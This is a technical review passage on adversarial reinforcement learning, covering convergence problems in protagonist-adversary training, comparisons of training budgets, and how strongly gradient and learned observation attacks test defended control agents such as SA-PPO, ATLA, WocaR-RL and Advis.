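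When training cycles, the final agent depends on when training stops. The protagonist passes through both $x = 1$ and $x = 0$ in each cycle. If the adversary can choose any $y$ from −2 to 2, a protagonist frozen at $x = 1$ has a worst-case return of −2, while one frozen at $x = 0$ has a worst-case return of 0.

### Stopping at the wrong point

Players can also come to rest somewhere other than the solution. One of the small games in the 2020 paper by Kamalaruban and colleagues has the return

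$$x^2y^2 - xy$$

with both numbers between −2 and 2. The solution is again (0, 0), but both gradients are also zero wherever $xy = 0.5$, and there the return is −0.25. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that if the players start with $xy$ above 0.5 and take very small gradient steps, they end up on that curve.

At the point $x = 1$, $y = 0.5$, the adversary has found its most damaging choice against $x = 1$, but any other $x$ would give the protagonist a higher return against $y = 0.5$. The protagonist doesn't move because its gradient is zero at a minimum, just as it would be at a maximum.

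A direct measure of convergence is how much each player could still gain if the other stood still:

$$G(\mu,\nu) = \max_{\mu'} J(\mu',\nu) - \min_{\nu'} J(\mu,\nu')$$

Here $J$ is the average return, and $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the current protagonist and adversary. The gap $G$ is zero only at a solution. At $x = 1$, $y = 0.5$ it is 2 − (−0.25) = 2.25, because the protagonist could get a return of 2 by switching to $x = -2$. Detecting this requires training a new protagonist against the frozen adversary, because a new adversary trained against the frozen protagonist would also arrive at −0.25.

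For neural networks, newly trained opponents give only a lower bound on the gap. A large measured gap shows that training has not converged, but a small one may mean that the new opponents were poorly trained.

### Four counts of training steps

To judge whether a method has trained for long enough, a reader needs to know what the paper counts as a training step. "A million training steps" could mean steps of the simulated environment, updates to the protagonist, updates to the adversary, or some measure of total computation. These counts usually rise together in ordinary training, but not in alternating training, because the program often collects separate data for each player. The 2023 paper *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* describes such a loop, in which the players take turns collecting data and each learns only from its own.

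The table compares a baseline with two ways of running an alternating method. It assumes equal turns and one update for every environment step.

| Count | Baseline | Alternating, same environment steps | Alternating, same protagonist updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environment steps | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Steps the protagonist learns from | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
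| Protagonist updates | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Adversary updates | 0 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| All updates (roughly, computation) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

In an invented example, the baseline scores 2,000 after 500,000 environment steps and 3,000 after a million. The alternating method scores 2,300 after a million steps, but its protagonist has learned from only 500,000 of them. The adversarially trained agent is therefore 700 points worse than the baseline at equal environment steps and 300 points better at equal protagonist experience. The first comparison is fair when simulation or time on a real robot is the main constraint. The second is better for finding out whether the adversary improves what the agent learns. A team can report both if it saves its baseline halfway through training.

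Action-robust training avoids the halving because both players learn from the same stored data, but it still has to update a second network. Andam and colleagues estimate that training a second agent, in their case an adversary that falsifies observations, roughly doubles the computation.

Two methods trained for the same number of environment steps can receive very different numbers of updates. Kamalaruban and colleagues proposed adding random noise to each gradient step so that the players don't get stuck. They trained every method for 500,000 environment steps, but their own method makes one update per round at first and up to 15 per round later. If a round corresponds to one environment step, each player in their method received about 4.7 million updates, more than nine times as many as with one update per step. They also tried 24 combinations of exploration settings for their method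 and 6 for the baselines.

Their method did better than the action-robust baseline under changed masses, over five training runs per task. Extra updates are probably not the whole explanation, because a version with a single noisy update per round was also competitive. But noisy updates without an adversary did as well as or better than ordinary updates with an adversary, so the noise may help for reasons unrelated to solving the game. On the robot tasks they measured returns and not the gap $G$, so the results don't show that their players came closer to a solution there.

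### The reversed update order

Unequal updates also obscure why performance fell when Tessler and colleagues reversed their schedule and gave the adversary more updates than the actor.

The theory that predicted no change for PR-MDP describes a much more demanding procedure than the one they ran. In each round, one player finds its best possible policy against the other, which is a complete reinforcement learning problem in itself. The other player then moves a fraction η of the way towards its new policy. The remaining error shrinks in each round by a factor of at most

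$$1 - \eta + \gamma\eta$$

where γ is the discount on later rewards. With γ = 0.99 and η = 1, the factor is 0.99, so the guarantee allows up to 458 rounds to cut the error to 1% of its initial size. With η = 0.1 it allows about 4,600. Tessler and colleagues replaced the complete solution with N gradient steps because convergence is hard to measure, and they describe the result as a heuristic. The fall in performance therefore doesn't contradict the theorem.

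They also suggest that the better-trained adversary may have driven the pair more quickly towards a poor solution. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of the actor's smaller share of the updates, but it is easy to believe that the actor was undertrained. Over 1.1 million total updates, a 10:1 schedule gives the actor 1,000,000 and a 1:10 schedule gives it 100,000.

One check that takes little compute would be to test the 10:1 agent as it was after its first 100,000 updates. If it already beats the finished 1:10 agent, too few updates can't explain the fall. If it scores as low as the 1:10 agent, undertraining becomes the likelier cause, and the next step would be to run the reversed schedule ten times as long. The same checks would help with NR-MDP, where the theory predicted a fall but an undertrained actor would also produce one.

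### Evidence of instability

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* reports that Kaiqing Zhang (not the Zhang whose team attacked observations), Hu and Başar showed in 2020 that RARL's training loop has stability and convergence problems even in simple linear-quadratic control. In such a problem, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the actions, and the cost is quadratic. Engineers can solve the version without an adversary exactly, so the trouble can't come from the complexity of a simulated robot.

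The 2023 paper's remedy is QARL, which starts with an adversary that acts at random and gradually makes its actions less random by reducing SAC's entropy weight, which the paper calls the temperature. QARL lowers the adversary's temperature while the protagonist's return stays above a threshold, and holds or raises it when the return falls below. This makes the training curve even harder to interpret, since the return may be steady only because QARL is adjusting the adversary. The temperature at the end of training shows whether the protagonist ever faced the adversary at full strength.

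The paper tested QARL on 15 control tasks with ten seeds. Against new adversaries, each trained against a frozen protagonist, QARL scored 4.2% higher than SAC, and RARL scored 5.7% lower than SAC. With changed physics and no adversary, QARL scored 48.7% higher than SAC, and RARL scored 10.1% higher. In a maze where the adversary could blow wind at a four-legged robot, RARL settled on a policy that failed, while QARL's robot learned to anchor one leg and push with the others. So RARL can stop at a poor policy on tasks that another method solves, but QARL's better return doesn't show that it reached a solution of the game.

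A later comparison gives QARL less support. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, from September 2026, makes two additions to QARL to produce RACER. It reran the earlier methods on four similar tasks with five seeds each, again training a new adversary against each frozen protagonist. The ± figures are standard deviations between training runs.

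| Task | RARL | QARL | RACER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker-Run | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 300 ± 47 |
| Hopper-Stand | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | 190 ± 191 |
| Cheetah-Run | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 310 ± 27 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 498.3 ± 0.6 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

QARL scored slightly below RARL on two tasks and slightly above it on the other two. With five runs and spreads this wide, QARL could still have a real advantage that the comparison didn't detect.

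One of RACER's changes concerns the critics. SAC trains two and uses the lower estimate. The paper reports that an adversary makes the two disagree more, which pulls the estimates down. If they give 100 and 60 and the true value is 80, training uses 60. RACER therefore adds a penalty for disagreement,

$$\lambda\,\frac{(q_1-q_2)^2}{4S}$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two estimates, $S$ is their average size and λ sets the strength. (The full formula adds a small constant to $S$.) The other change discourages the adversary from attacking when the robot is already close to falling.

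As printed, the penalty is too small to do much. Both critics already learn to match a common target $z$, and their ordinary loss can be rewritten as

$$(q_1-z)^2+(q_2-z)^2 = 2\left(\tfrac{q_1+q_2}{2}-z\right)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(q_1-q_2)^2$$

Ordinary training already penalises disagreement, with a weight of one half. With λ = 0.0001, the value the paper favours, and estimates averaging 80, RACER raises that weight by less than a millionth. Either the code scales the penalty differently, or the gain that the paper attributes to the penalty has another cause, possibly chance. On Walker-Run under changed physics, the return was 214 with no penalty, 239 with λ = 0.00001, 264 with 0.0001, 205 with 0.001 and 216 with 0.01, with standard deviations of about 50.

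Agreement between critics would be a poor test of convergence anyway, because two critics can agree on a wrong value.

### A plateau in a wind-farm study

*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a misleading plateau. The protagonist controls two simulated turbines, one downwind of the other. Turning the upwind turbine slightly away from the wind steers its wake aside, so the downwind one can produce more power. The adversary falsifies the readings of wind, turbine angle and power. The reward is the power gained or lost relative to a controller that doesn't steer the wake.

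The comparison covered three training schemes. In the Arms Race, each new protagonist trains against only the latest adversary. In Synthetic Self-Play, it trains against all earlier adversaries. In Self-Play, both players learn at the same time. Each iteration lasted 250,000 time steps, but Self-Play used one simulator while the other schemes used six, and the intervals between updates also differed.

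Quick and colleagues treat a plateau in each protagonist's return against its matching adversary as a sign of convergence. Only Self-Play seemed to reach a plateau, with the adversary dominating the protagonist. Returns under the other two schemes kept fluctuating, and they think it likely that none of the three will ever converge. They infer this from the curves and have not proved it, and they warn that other seeds would almost certainly give different results.

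The fluctuations included a good deal of forgetting by both protagonists and adversaries. The Arms Race protagonists got worse at working with accurate sensors, reached a low at iteration 4 and later recovered. In both schemes with separate iterations, later adversaries did less damage to a standard model-based controller than the first one did.

Yet the most robust protagonist came from the Arms Race, which had not converged. In its worst result against the strongest adversaries from each scheme, it produced 7.9% more power than the controller without wake steering, while a protagonist trained with scripted sensor noise produced 39% less. So training can yield a useful agent without converging, if researchers save and test the intermediate agents.

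The 7.9% may make the chosen agent look better than it is. Quick and colleagues picked it from many agents because it had the best average return, and tested it in the same kind of standard wind conditions. They also tested it against a few selected adversaries, which may not have included the one trained against it. Leaving that adversary out could matter, because Arms Race adversaries consistently dominated their matching protagonists.

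### Cut-offs and further checks

Stopping training too early in a comparison puts slower methods at a disadvantage. In their 2026 comparison of defences against falsified observations, Andam and colleagues left out ACoE because it had not converged after 2 million training steps. ACoE trains an agent to keep its returns under attack close to its normal returns. It needs two extra networks, one to estimate the difference between those returns and another to predict rewards in nearby states. It collects no extra data, but the extra networks require more computation per environment step than plain PPO.

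A reader may infer that ACoE hadn't settled in this implementation, with these settings, by that point. This is useful to someone who can only train for 2 million steps. It doesn't follow that ACoE would fail with longer training or different settings, or that its finished agents would be less robust than the others. Excluding ACoE also doesn't show that the remaining methods had converged. Andam and colleagues can claim that their own method is the best of those they included, but how it compares with a fully trained ACoE is unknown.

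Leaving a method out is more cautious than scoring it zero, but it hides information. A better report would show ACoE's learning curves for every seed and its return at the cut-off, with a note that training was unfinished. Training ACoE for as long as in its original paper would help show whether it learns slowly or the reimplementation is faulty.

For two-player methods, a longer run helps show whether training has converged only if the protagonist is tested against adversaries other than the one it trained with. A team could double the training time, save the protagonist at several points and train new adversaries against each frozen copy, using the same training budget for each copy. If the return under these new attacks is still rising, training isn't finished. If it rises and falls from one copy to the next, the players may be cycling. If it is steady but far below the return during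 training, the original adversary had probably stopped learning or become too predictable.

Playing every saved protagonist against every saved adversary takes less compute because it needs no new training. If a late protagonist loses to an adversary that an earlier one could beat, it has forgotten how to beat that adversary, even if the learning curve looks flat.

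## Do the gains survive stronger attacks?

Only some of the gains survive. In September 2026, Andam and colleagues tested six kinds of defended agent against a far larger set of learned attackers than earlier papers had used. On HalfCheetah, two of the older defences kept more than three quarters of their clean return under every attack, and another lost all of it. These attacks falsify observations, so the results don't show how RARL or action-robust agents would do against a stronger adversary that pushes the robot or takes over its motors.

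### Why a measured worst case is an upper bound

A paper can report only the lowest return among the attacks its authors tried:

$$\min_{\nu\,\in\,\text{tried}} J(\pi,\nu)\;\ge\;\min_{\nu\,\in\,\text{permitted}} J(\pi,\nu)$$

Here $J(\pi,\nu)$ is the average return of a trained agent $\pi$ under attack $\nu$. The left side is the published worst case and the right side is the true one, so if the published value is 3,000, the true value is at most 3,000, apart from sampling noise.

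A weak attack makes any agent look robust and can also lead to the wrong ranking of agents. For their ATLA paper, Zhang and colleagues ran six attacks on the same trained agents. The table gives average returns under five of the attacks for ordinary PPO and SA-PPO, the group's earlier defence.

| Attack | HalfCheetah, PPO | HalfCheetah, SA-PPO | Ant, PPO | Ant, SA-PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
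| None | 7,117 | 3,632 | 5,687 | 4,292 |
| Random noise | 5,486 | 3,619 | 5,261 | 4,986 |
| Critic attack | 5,761 | 3,589 | 4,934 | 4,805 |
| Maximal action difference | 1,836 | 3,624 | 1,759 | 4,662 |
| Robust Sarsa | 489 | 3,283 | 268 | 3,412 |
| Learned attacker | −660 | 3,028 | −872 | 2,511 |

Ordinary PPO looks better than the defended agent on both tasks under random noise and under the critic attack, which uses an estimate of future return to choose the false reading. Under the learned attacker, the ordinary agents move backwards and earn negative returns, while the defended ones keep more than half of their clean return. A reader who saw only the first three rows of the table would have concluded that the defence was useless. In the notes on their code, Zhang and colleagues advise against judging PPO agents by random noise or the critic attack.

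### Gradient attacks

The simplest calculated attack is FGSM, the fast gradient sign method. It starts from a loss $L$ that grows as the policy moves away from the action it would choose on the true observation $o$. The gradient of $L$ shows, for each number in the observation, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. FGSM then moves every number by the full budget in the damaging direction:

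$$\tilde{o} = o + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_o L\big)$$

PGD, or projected gradient descent, takes $K$ smaller steps of size $\eta$ and recalculates the gradient after each one. If a step moves a value outside the range from $o-\varepsilon$ to $o+\varepsilon$, PGD clips it back into that range. PGD usually finds a higher loss than FGSM because the best direction can change between steps.

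Both attacks are designed to change the agent's current action rather than to lower the return directly. A wrong action may do no harm, or the robot may recover from it a moment later. An attack that raises the loss more than another can therefore lower the return less.

The step size affects how much of the budget PGD uses. RoAd-RL, the library by Mohan and colleagues, takes ten steps of ε/10 by default. If the attack starts from the true observation, a number in that observation reaches the edge of the budget only if all ten steps push it the same way. If eight steps raise a joint angle and two lower it, the angle ends up only 0.6ε from its true value. FGSM moves each number by the full ε unless its gradient is zero. Ahmed's path-finding study used PGD steps of 2ε/K, where K is the number of steps, so with K = 10, five steps in the same direction are enough to reach the edge.

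### Six agents in RoAd-RL

Mohan and colleagues trained DQN, PPO and SAC agents on LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, and on Highway, where it drives in traffic. They tested these six agents under three gradient attacks, with and without defences that alter the observation before the policy receives it. One of the attacks, JSMA, changes only the two most influential numbers in the observation at each step. They ran each configuration for 600 test episodes, 40 for each combination of five attack budgets and three seeds, which were used for testing and not for training.

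The paper reports 192 configurations, which combine six agents, four attack settings (including no attack) and eight defence settings (including no defence). The results table has only seven defence settings, which would make 168 configurations. The missing setting is probably a defence that clips observations to [−1, 1], since the library includes it.

The score is the area under the curve of return against budget, divided by the same area for the agent with no attack. A score of 1 therefore means no loss. These are the scores without a defence:

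| Agent | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LunarLander, DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
| LunarLander, SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| Highway, DQN | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 |
| Highway, PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway, SAC | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 |

An agent can score well on area under the curve and still collapse at the largest budget. The budgets run from 0 to 0.05. If straight lines join the points, an agent that kept its full return up to 0.025 but earned nothing at 0.05 would still score 0.75.

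On LunarLander, the PPO agent scored well above 1 under every attack. Mohan and colleagues attribute this to a weak policy rather than robustness. The agent's best average return over 200 training episodes was 122.5, compared with 273.4 for DQN and 286.0 for SAC. If an agent's usual action is poor, an attack that pushes it towards another one may help. Dividing by a small clean return also exaggerates any change. With one defence, which cuts back unusual readings, the agent scored about −16.6. If its clean return were 122.5, that score would mean an average return of about −2,000, so the clean return in the test was probably much lower. A score of 1.4 may therefore represent a gain of only a few points.

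The Highway PPO agent's results are even stranger, because it scored exactly 1.000 in all 21 cells of the table, under every attack and with every defence. Two of those defences cut the SAC agent's score on the same task to between 0.15 and 0.32, so they can disrupt a driving agent. This suggests that the PPO policy ignores its observations, for instance by choosing the same action at every step. If so, no false reading could change its actions, and its scores would not show whether Highway is a safe environment or whether a defence works.

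Other possible explanations are that the policy responds only to changes larger than any in the test, or that the program did not pass the altered observations to this agent. An easy check would be to count the different actions the agent takes in clean episodes, then replace its observations with zeros and see whether its actions or return change.

On LunarLander, FGSM did more damage to the DQN agent than PGD did. Mohan and colleagues suggest that a single step was enough to move the observation across a boundary where the agent's choice changes. PGD's small steps may also have contributed, because they could often have stopped short of the edge of the budget. Rerunning PGD with steps of ε/5 would test this. The difference could also be due to chance, since the table has no error bars. PGD did far more damage than FGSM to the SAC agent, so small steps don't always weaken it. But for SAC,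 the library limits the length of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each number, so the two comparisons are not quite alike.

The defences in RoAd-RL also had an easy test, because the library calculates each attack on the undefended policy and applies the defence afterwards, so the attack doesn't account for the defence. Averaging the last three observations raised the SAC agent's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752. An attacker that accounted for the averaging could perturb three consecutive observations in the same direction, and the average would preserve the perturbation. On Highway, this smoothing cut the SAC agent's score from about 1.00 to 0.54, although the abstract says that it "consistently achieves strong performance".

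### Restarts in the path-finding study

PGD can begin at a random point within the budget, and some starting points lead to more damaging observations than others. Ahmed's main results use one random start. As a check, Ahmed reran PGD with five starts and reported the lowest of the five success rates:

| Policy | Success at ε = 0.20 | Success at ε = 0.30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PPO | 72.5% | 42.5% |
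| Adversarial training | 79.2% | 68.3% |
| Adversarial training and fine-tuning | 82.5% | 75.8% |

The three policies kept the same order, and success fell by 3 to 8 percentage points compared with a single start. Part of that fall may be noise, because the lowest of five noisy estimates tends to be too low, and each estimate came from only 30 episodes. A stronger check would use the most damaging of the five starts at every time step.

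More surprisingly, PGD was a weak attack. At ε = 0.20, ordinary PPO still had 72.5% success under PGD with five starts, but only 2.5% under FGSM, which takes a single step. The fully trained policy led ordinary PPO by only 10 points in this PGD test, compared with 75 points at the same budget under each policy's most damaging setting. The restart check therefore supports the ranking, but it uses an attack far weaker than the worst case.

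Step size is an unlikely explanation this time, since Ahmed's PGD can reach the edge of the allowed perturbation range in five steps. FGSM might push an agent into the same wrong move repeatedly, so it never gets past an obstacle, while PGD's random starts produce varied mistakes that it can recover from. The PGD code might also contain a bug. Recording how often each attack changes an action, and which action replaces it, would help distinguish these explanations. Ahmed acknowledges that stronger attacks may lower the reported figures, and the tests included no learned attacker.

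### Learned attackers

A learned attacker can plan ahead. It can let a harmless step pass and wait until the robot is off balance. SA-RL, the attack that Zhang and colleagues introduced with ATLA, works as follows:

1. Freeze the finished agent and create a separate policy network for the adversary.
2. Show the adversary the true observation. It outputs a change to each number, and the program clips the changes to the budget.
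3. Pass the false observation to the agent, which chooses an action. The simulator moves the robot and returns a reward.
4. Give the adversary the same reward with the sign reversed.
5. After a batch of such steps, update the adversary with PPO, and repeat.

Because the agent is frozen, the adversary faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the agent is part of the environment. The best solution to this problem is the most damaging attack possible, but the adversary is a neural network and may learn too poorly to find it.

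SA-RL's adversary has to choose a change for every number in the observation, which is hard for robots with many sensors. In PA-AD, which Yanchao Sun and colleagues introduced in 2022, the adversary chooses a bad action instead, and a gradient step then finds a false observation that pushes the agent towards that action. On HalfCheetah, this means the adversary outputs 6 numbers instead of 17. Robust Sarsa takes less computation than either. It trains a network to estimate the frozen agent's future return from each state and action, and uses that network's gradient to find observations that lead to low-value actions.

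Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) ran both PGD and PA-AD on agents that play Atari games in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*. On BankHeist, two defences that seemed almost perfect under PGD lost more than half their score under PA-AD. A DQN agent with the SA defence scored 1,245 with no attack, 1,176 under PGD and 489 under PA-AD. An agent with the RADIAL defence scored 1,178, 1,176 and 508. Both PGD entries are 1,176 ± 63, so one of them may be a copying error.

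But a learned attacker is not always the strongest attack. For their best ATLA agent on HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues report a return of 5,058 under the learned attacker in their notes on the code, while the paper gives 4,806 as the lowest return under all six attacks. Most likely, one of the other five lowered the return further.

### The defences and their original claims

Andam and colleagues compared their own method with five earlier ones:

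- SA-regularisation, the defence in SA-PPO, penalises the policy if a shift within the budget can change its action much. In Zhang and colleagues' 2021 tests, it raised the lowest measured return on Walker2d from 1,086 to 2,908.
- RADIAL calculates how far a perturbation within the budget could move the network's outputs, and trains the agent on a pessimistic version of its loss. Oikarinen and colleagues proposed it in 2021.
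- ATLA trains the agent and an SA-RL attacker in turns. Zhang and colleagues claimed the best results of the time for a version that also had a memory and the SA penalty.
- PA-ATLA follows the same scheme with a PA-AD attacker. Liang and colleagues describe it as the state of the art before their own method.
- WocaR-RL trains an extra critic to estimate the return if an attacker forced the worst reachable action at every future step, so it needs no attacker during training. Liang and colleagues claimed 20% more worst-case return than PA-ATLA on Walker2d, with about half the training samples.

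The memory in ATLA addresses a weakness that a smoother network can't remove. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this weakness in a small grid world, using an agent whose policy is an exact table rather than a neural network. An adversary that shifted the agent's apparent position by one cell could repeatedly send it into a trap. A policy that also used earlier observations avoided almost all of the damage.

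Andam and colleagues' method, Advis, reuses the episodes from ordinary training and needs neither an attacker nor an extra network. For each recorded action, it calculates how much an attack could change the action's probability. If an attack could cut the probability of a good action from 0.4 to 0.2, the rest of that episode counts half as much. Advis uses the weighted average of the returns to estimate performance under attack, and trains the agent to increase it.

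### 2,328 attackers per agent

To compare the methods, Andam and colleagues wrote advrl, a library with each defence in a single file. In older code, one file often contained several defences and the tests, and each new method built on the last. The library saves the exact training command, the normaliser's statistics (which others need to convert the budgets) and the return of every test episode.

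They trained the attackers from a grid of settings, such as learning rates, with 432 combinations for PA-AD, 200 for SA-RL and 144 for Robust Sarsa. With three seeds each, this gave 2,328 attackers, compared with the 30 to 200 they describe as typical. Some earlier searches were also large. Zhang and colleagues' script for attacking Ant generates 216 settings for SA-RL alone, slightly more than the 200 here. The total of 2,328 is larger partly because it counts each combination three times, once per seed.

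They found, using PA-AD attackers, that the strongest attacker settings often don't carry over from one agent to another. They attacked six defences with the same 432 settings and listed the strongest 5% against each, about 22 settings. They measured the overlap between these lists with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of settings on both lists divided by the number on either. If two lists of 22 share four settings, the similarity is 4/40, or 0.1. The overlaps were low, so a team that tunes its attacker on the baseline and reuses the settings on its own method could accidentally make its method look robust.

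Low overlap could also come from noise. If a hundred settings are almost equally strong, the top 22 may differ each time, even against the same agent. Comparing the lists from two seeds of the same defence would show how much overlap to expect. A single setting is an unreliable test in either case, so the practical advice still holds.

Testing all six methods with this search took about 8,292 CPU-hours per task, or roughly 36 minutes per attacker. A smaller search may sometimes be enough. Andam and colleagues tried random searches of 7 to 56 Robust Sarsa settings against PA-ATLA agents. None found a stronger attack than the grid of 144 settings, but the larger random searches came close.

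They also argue against averaging over attackers. In one comparison of five agents, an agent that failed completely under some attacks scored higher on both mean and median than one that never did. They therefore report the lowest return and the average return over the worst few per cent of attackers.

### Scores and rankings

The table gives clean return and the lowest return under any of the attackers.

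| Method | HalfCheetah, clean | HalfCheetah, attacked | Hopper, clean | Hopper, attacked | Walker2d, clean | Walker2d, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SA-regularisation | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,555 | 1,129 | 6,129 | 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 | 4,028 | 3,487 | 859 | 3,114 | 543 |
| ATLA | 5,401 | 343 | 3,261 | 869 | 6,132 | 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 1,934 | 3,106 | 615 | 5,781 | 1,624 |
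| WocaR-RL | 5,666 | −89 | 3,317 | 596 | 6,403 | 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 | 4,111 | 2,600 | 1,569 | 4,627 | 2,155 |

Under attack, Advis ranked first and WocaR-RL last on all three tasks. On Walker2d, WocaR-RL had the highest clean return but about a ninth of PA-ATLA's return under attack, the reverse of what Liang and colleagues claimed. The order of the other four methods depended on the task. PA-ATLA, for example, ranked second on Walker2d and fifth on Hopper. RADIAL lost almost no return under attack on HalfCheetah but had the lowest clean return on Walker2d.

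Testing with several kinds of attacker made a large difference. On Walker2d, PA-ATLA scored 3,737 points against PA-AD, the kind of attacker it had trained with, and 4,701 against SA-RL, but only 1,624 against Robust Sarsa. Robust Sarsa was the strongest attack in 10 of the 18 combinations of method and task, even though the tests included the fewest attackers of that kind. PA-AD, which Liang and colleagues had called the strongest existing attack, was the strongest in only one combination, despite having the most attackers.

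The PA-AD attack in advrl may therefore be weaker than the original. The main text correctly says that the attack finds the observation that brings the agent's action closest to the one the adversary chose. The formula in the appendix omits the adversary's choice and moves the agent's action as far as possible from normal. If the code did that, the adversary's training would have no effect. The omission is probably a writing error, since different PA-AD settings gave very different returns. The code is still worth checking, because if PA-AD is weak, some of the true worst cases are lower than the table shows.

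Advis's lead also calls for caution, because its inventors ran the test and chose each method's settings using the same attackers they report results against. This inflates every method's results, especially when there are many settings to choose from. If they tried every combination listed, SA-regularisation and RADIAL had at most 72 settings each, while Advis had 135, before counting its three ways of weighting episodes and three versions of its loss. WocaR-RL had up to 324, so a small search doesn't explain its last place. Testing against new attackers, trained after the settings were chosen, would give a fairer comparison.

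Advis's lead also varies with the test. Under Robust Sarsa on Hopper, Advis beat SA-regularisation by 640 points at ε = 0.05 but by only 37 at ε = 0.1. On Walker2d, Advis beat SA-regularisation against the worst 2% of attackers but did worse over a broader share. When A3C replaced PPO as the learning algorithm, the two methods were within 4 points on Hopper. Advis also had the lowest clean return of the six methods on Hopper, so someone who expects few attacks might reasonably choose another method.

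### Departures from the published figures

Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper includes two of the same methods with a similar kind of network (one without a memory) and the same budgets. These are the lowest returns under attack in each study:

| Method | HalfCheetah, 2021 | HalfCheetah, 2026 | Hopper, 2021 | Hopper, 2026 | Walker2d, 2021 | Walker2d, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
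| Ordinary PPO | −660 | not reported | 636 | not reported | 1,086 | not reported |
| SA-regularisation | 3,028 | 3,796 | 1,076 | 1,129 | 2,908 | 401 |
| ATLA | 2,170 | 343 | 976 | 869 | 2,213 | 222 |

SA-regularisation held up on HalfCheetah and Hopper, where its new figures are slightly higher than the old ones, but collapsed on Walker2d. ATLA collapsed on both HalfCheetah and Walker2d. SA-regularisation beat ATLA on all three tasks in both studies. (The text of the 2021 paper claims that ATLA won on Hopper and Walker2d, but its own table shows the opposite.)

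The missing figures for ordinary PPO are a serious gap because the 2026 results only rank defences against each other. They can't show how much any defence gains over an undefended agent facing the same attackers. ATLA's 222 on Walker2d is well below the 1,086 that ordinary PPO scored in 2021, but ordinary PPO might have scored even lower than 222 against the new attackers.

Several changes besides the larger number of attackers could explain the collapses. Andam and colleagues trained new agents in a newer version of the simulator. They gave every agent 2 million steps, while Liang and colleagues had trained ATLA for about 5 million, possibly shared between the agent and its adversary. Andam and colleagues also tested ATLA and PA-ATLA without the memory or the SA penalty, so their comparison left out the strongest ATLA version of 2021, which had both and scored 4,806 on HalfCheetah.

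The averaging method also changed. Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean over test episodes, which leaves out the best and worst quarters. On Walker2d, SA-regularisation scores 401 with a standard deviation of 2,097. If the agent either fell early with 400 points or finished with 6,100, that spread would mean it finished in about 16% of episodes, and its ordinary mean would be about 1,300. The drop from 2,908 would still be large, but smaller than the drop to 401 in the table.

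Some of the reimplementations also differ from the code behind the original results. RADIAL's released code used a different loss from the one in its paper, and advrl follows the paper. WocaR-RL's original code used a perturbation of 0.01 on every task to compute which actions an attacker could force, while advrl gradually raises the perturbation to the full budget. On HalfCheetah the full budget is 0.15, so advrl's version trains against a much more pessimistic estimate, which may have hurt its results. Andam and colleagues also found that the released WocaR-RL code lacks the weights that make the penalty stronger in critical states. Liang and colleagues had reported that those weights improved robustness in an experiment, so the released code may not be the version they used.

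Andam and colleagues also found a bug in the original SA-regularisation code. One way to calculate the penalty is to search for the false observation that changes the policy's output most. The search starts at the true observation, where the gradient is zero, so it needs random noise to start moving. The code multiplied that noise by the step size an extra time. With ten steps and Hopper's budget of 0.075, the step size is 0.0075, which makes the noise about 130 times too small. The noise was even smaller early in training, when the budget was close to zero. Most later codebases copied the bug. It shouldn't have affected the SA-PPO agents of 2021, which calculated the penalty another way, but the best ATLA version relied on this search.

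The collapses are therefore stronger evidence against these defences as Andam and colleagues rebuilt them than against the original agents. Zhang and colleagues released their trained agents and the strongest attackers they had found. Running the larger set of attackers against those agents in the old simulator would show how much of the collapses comes from the attacks alone.
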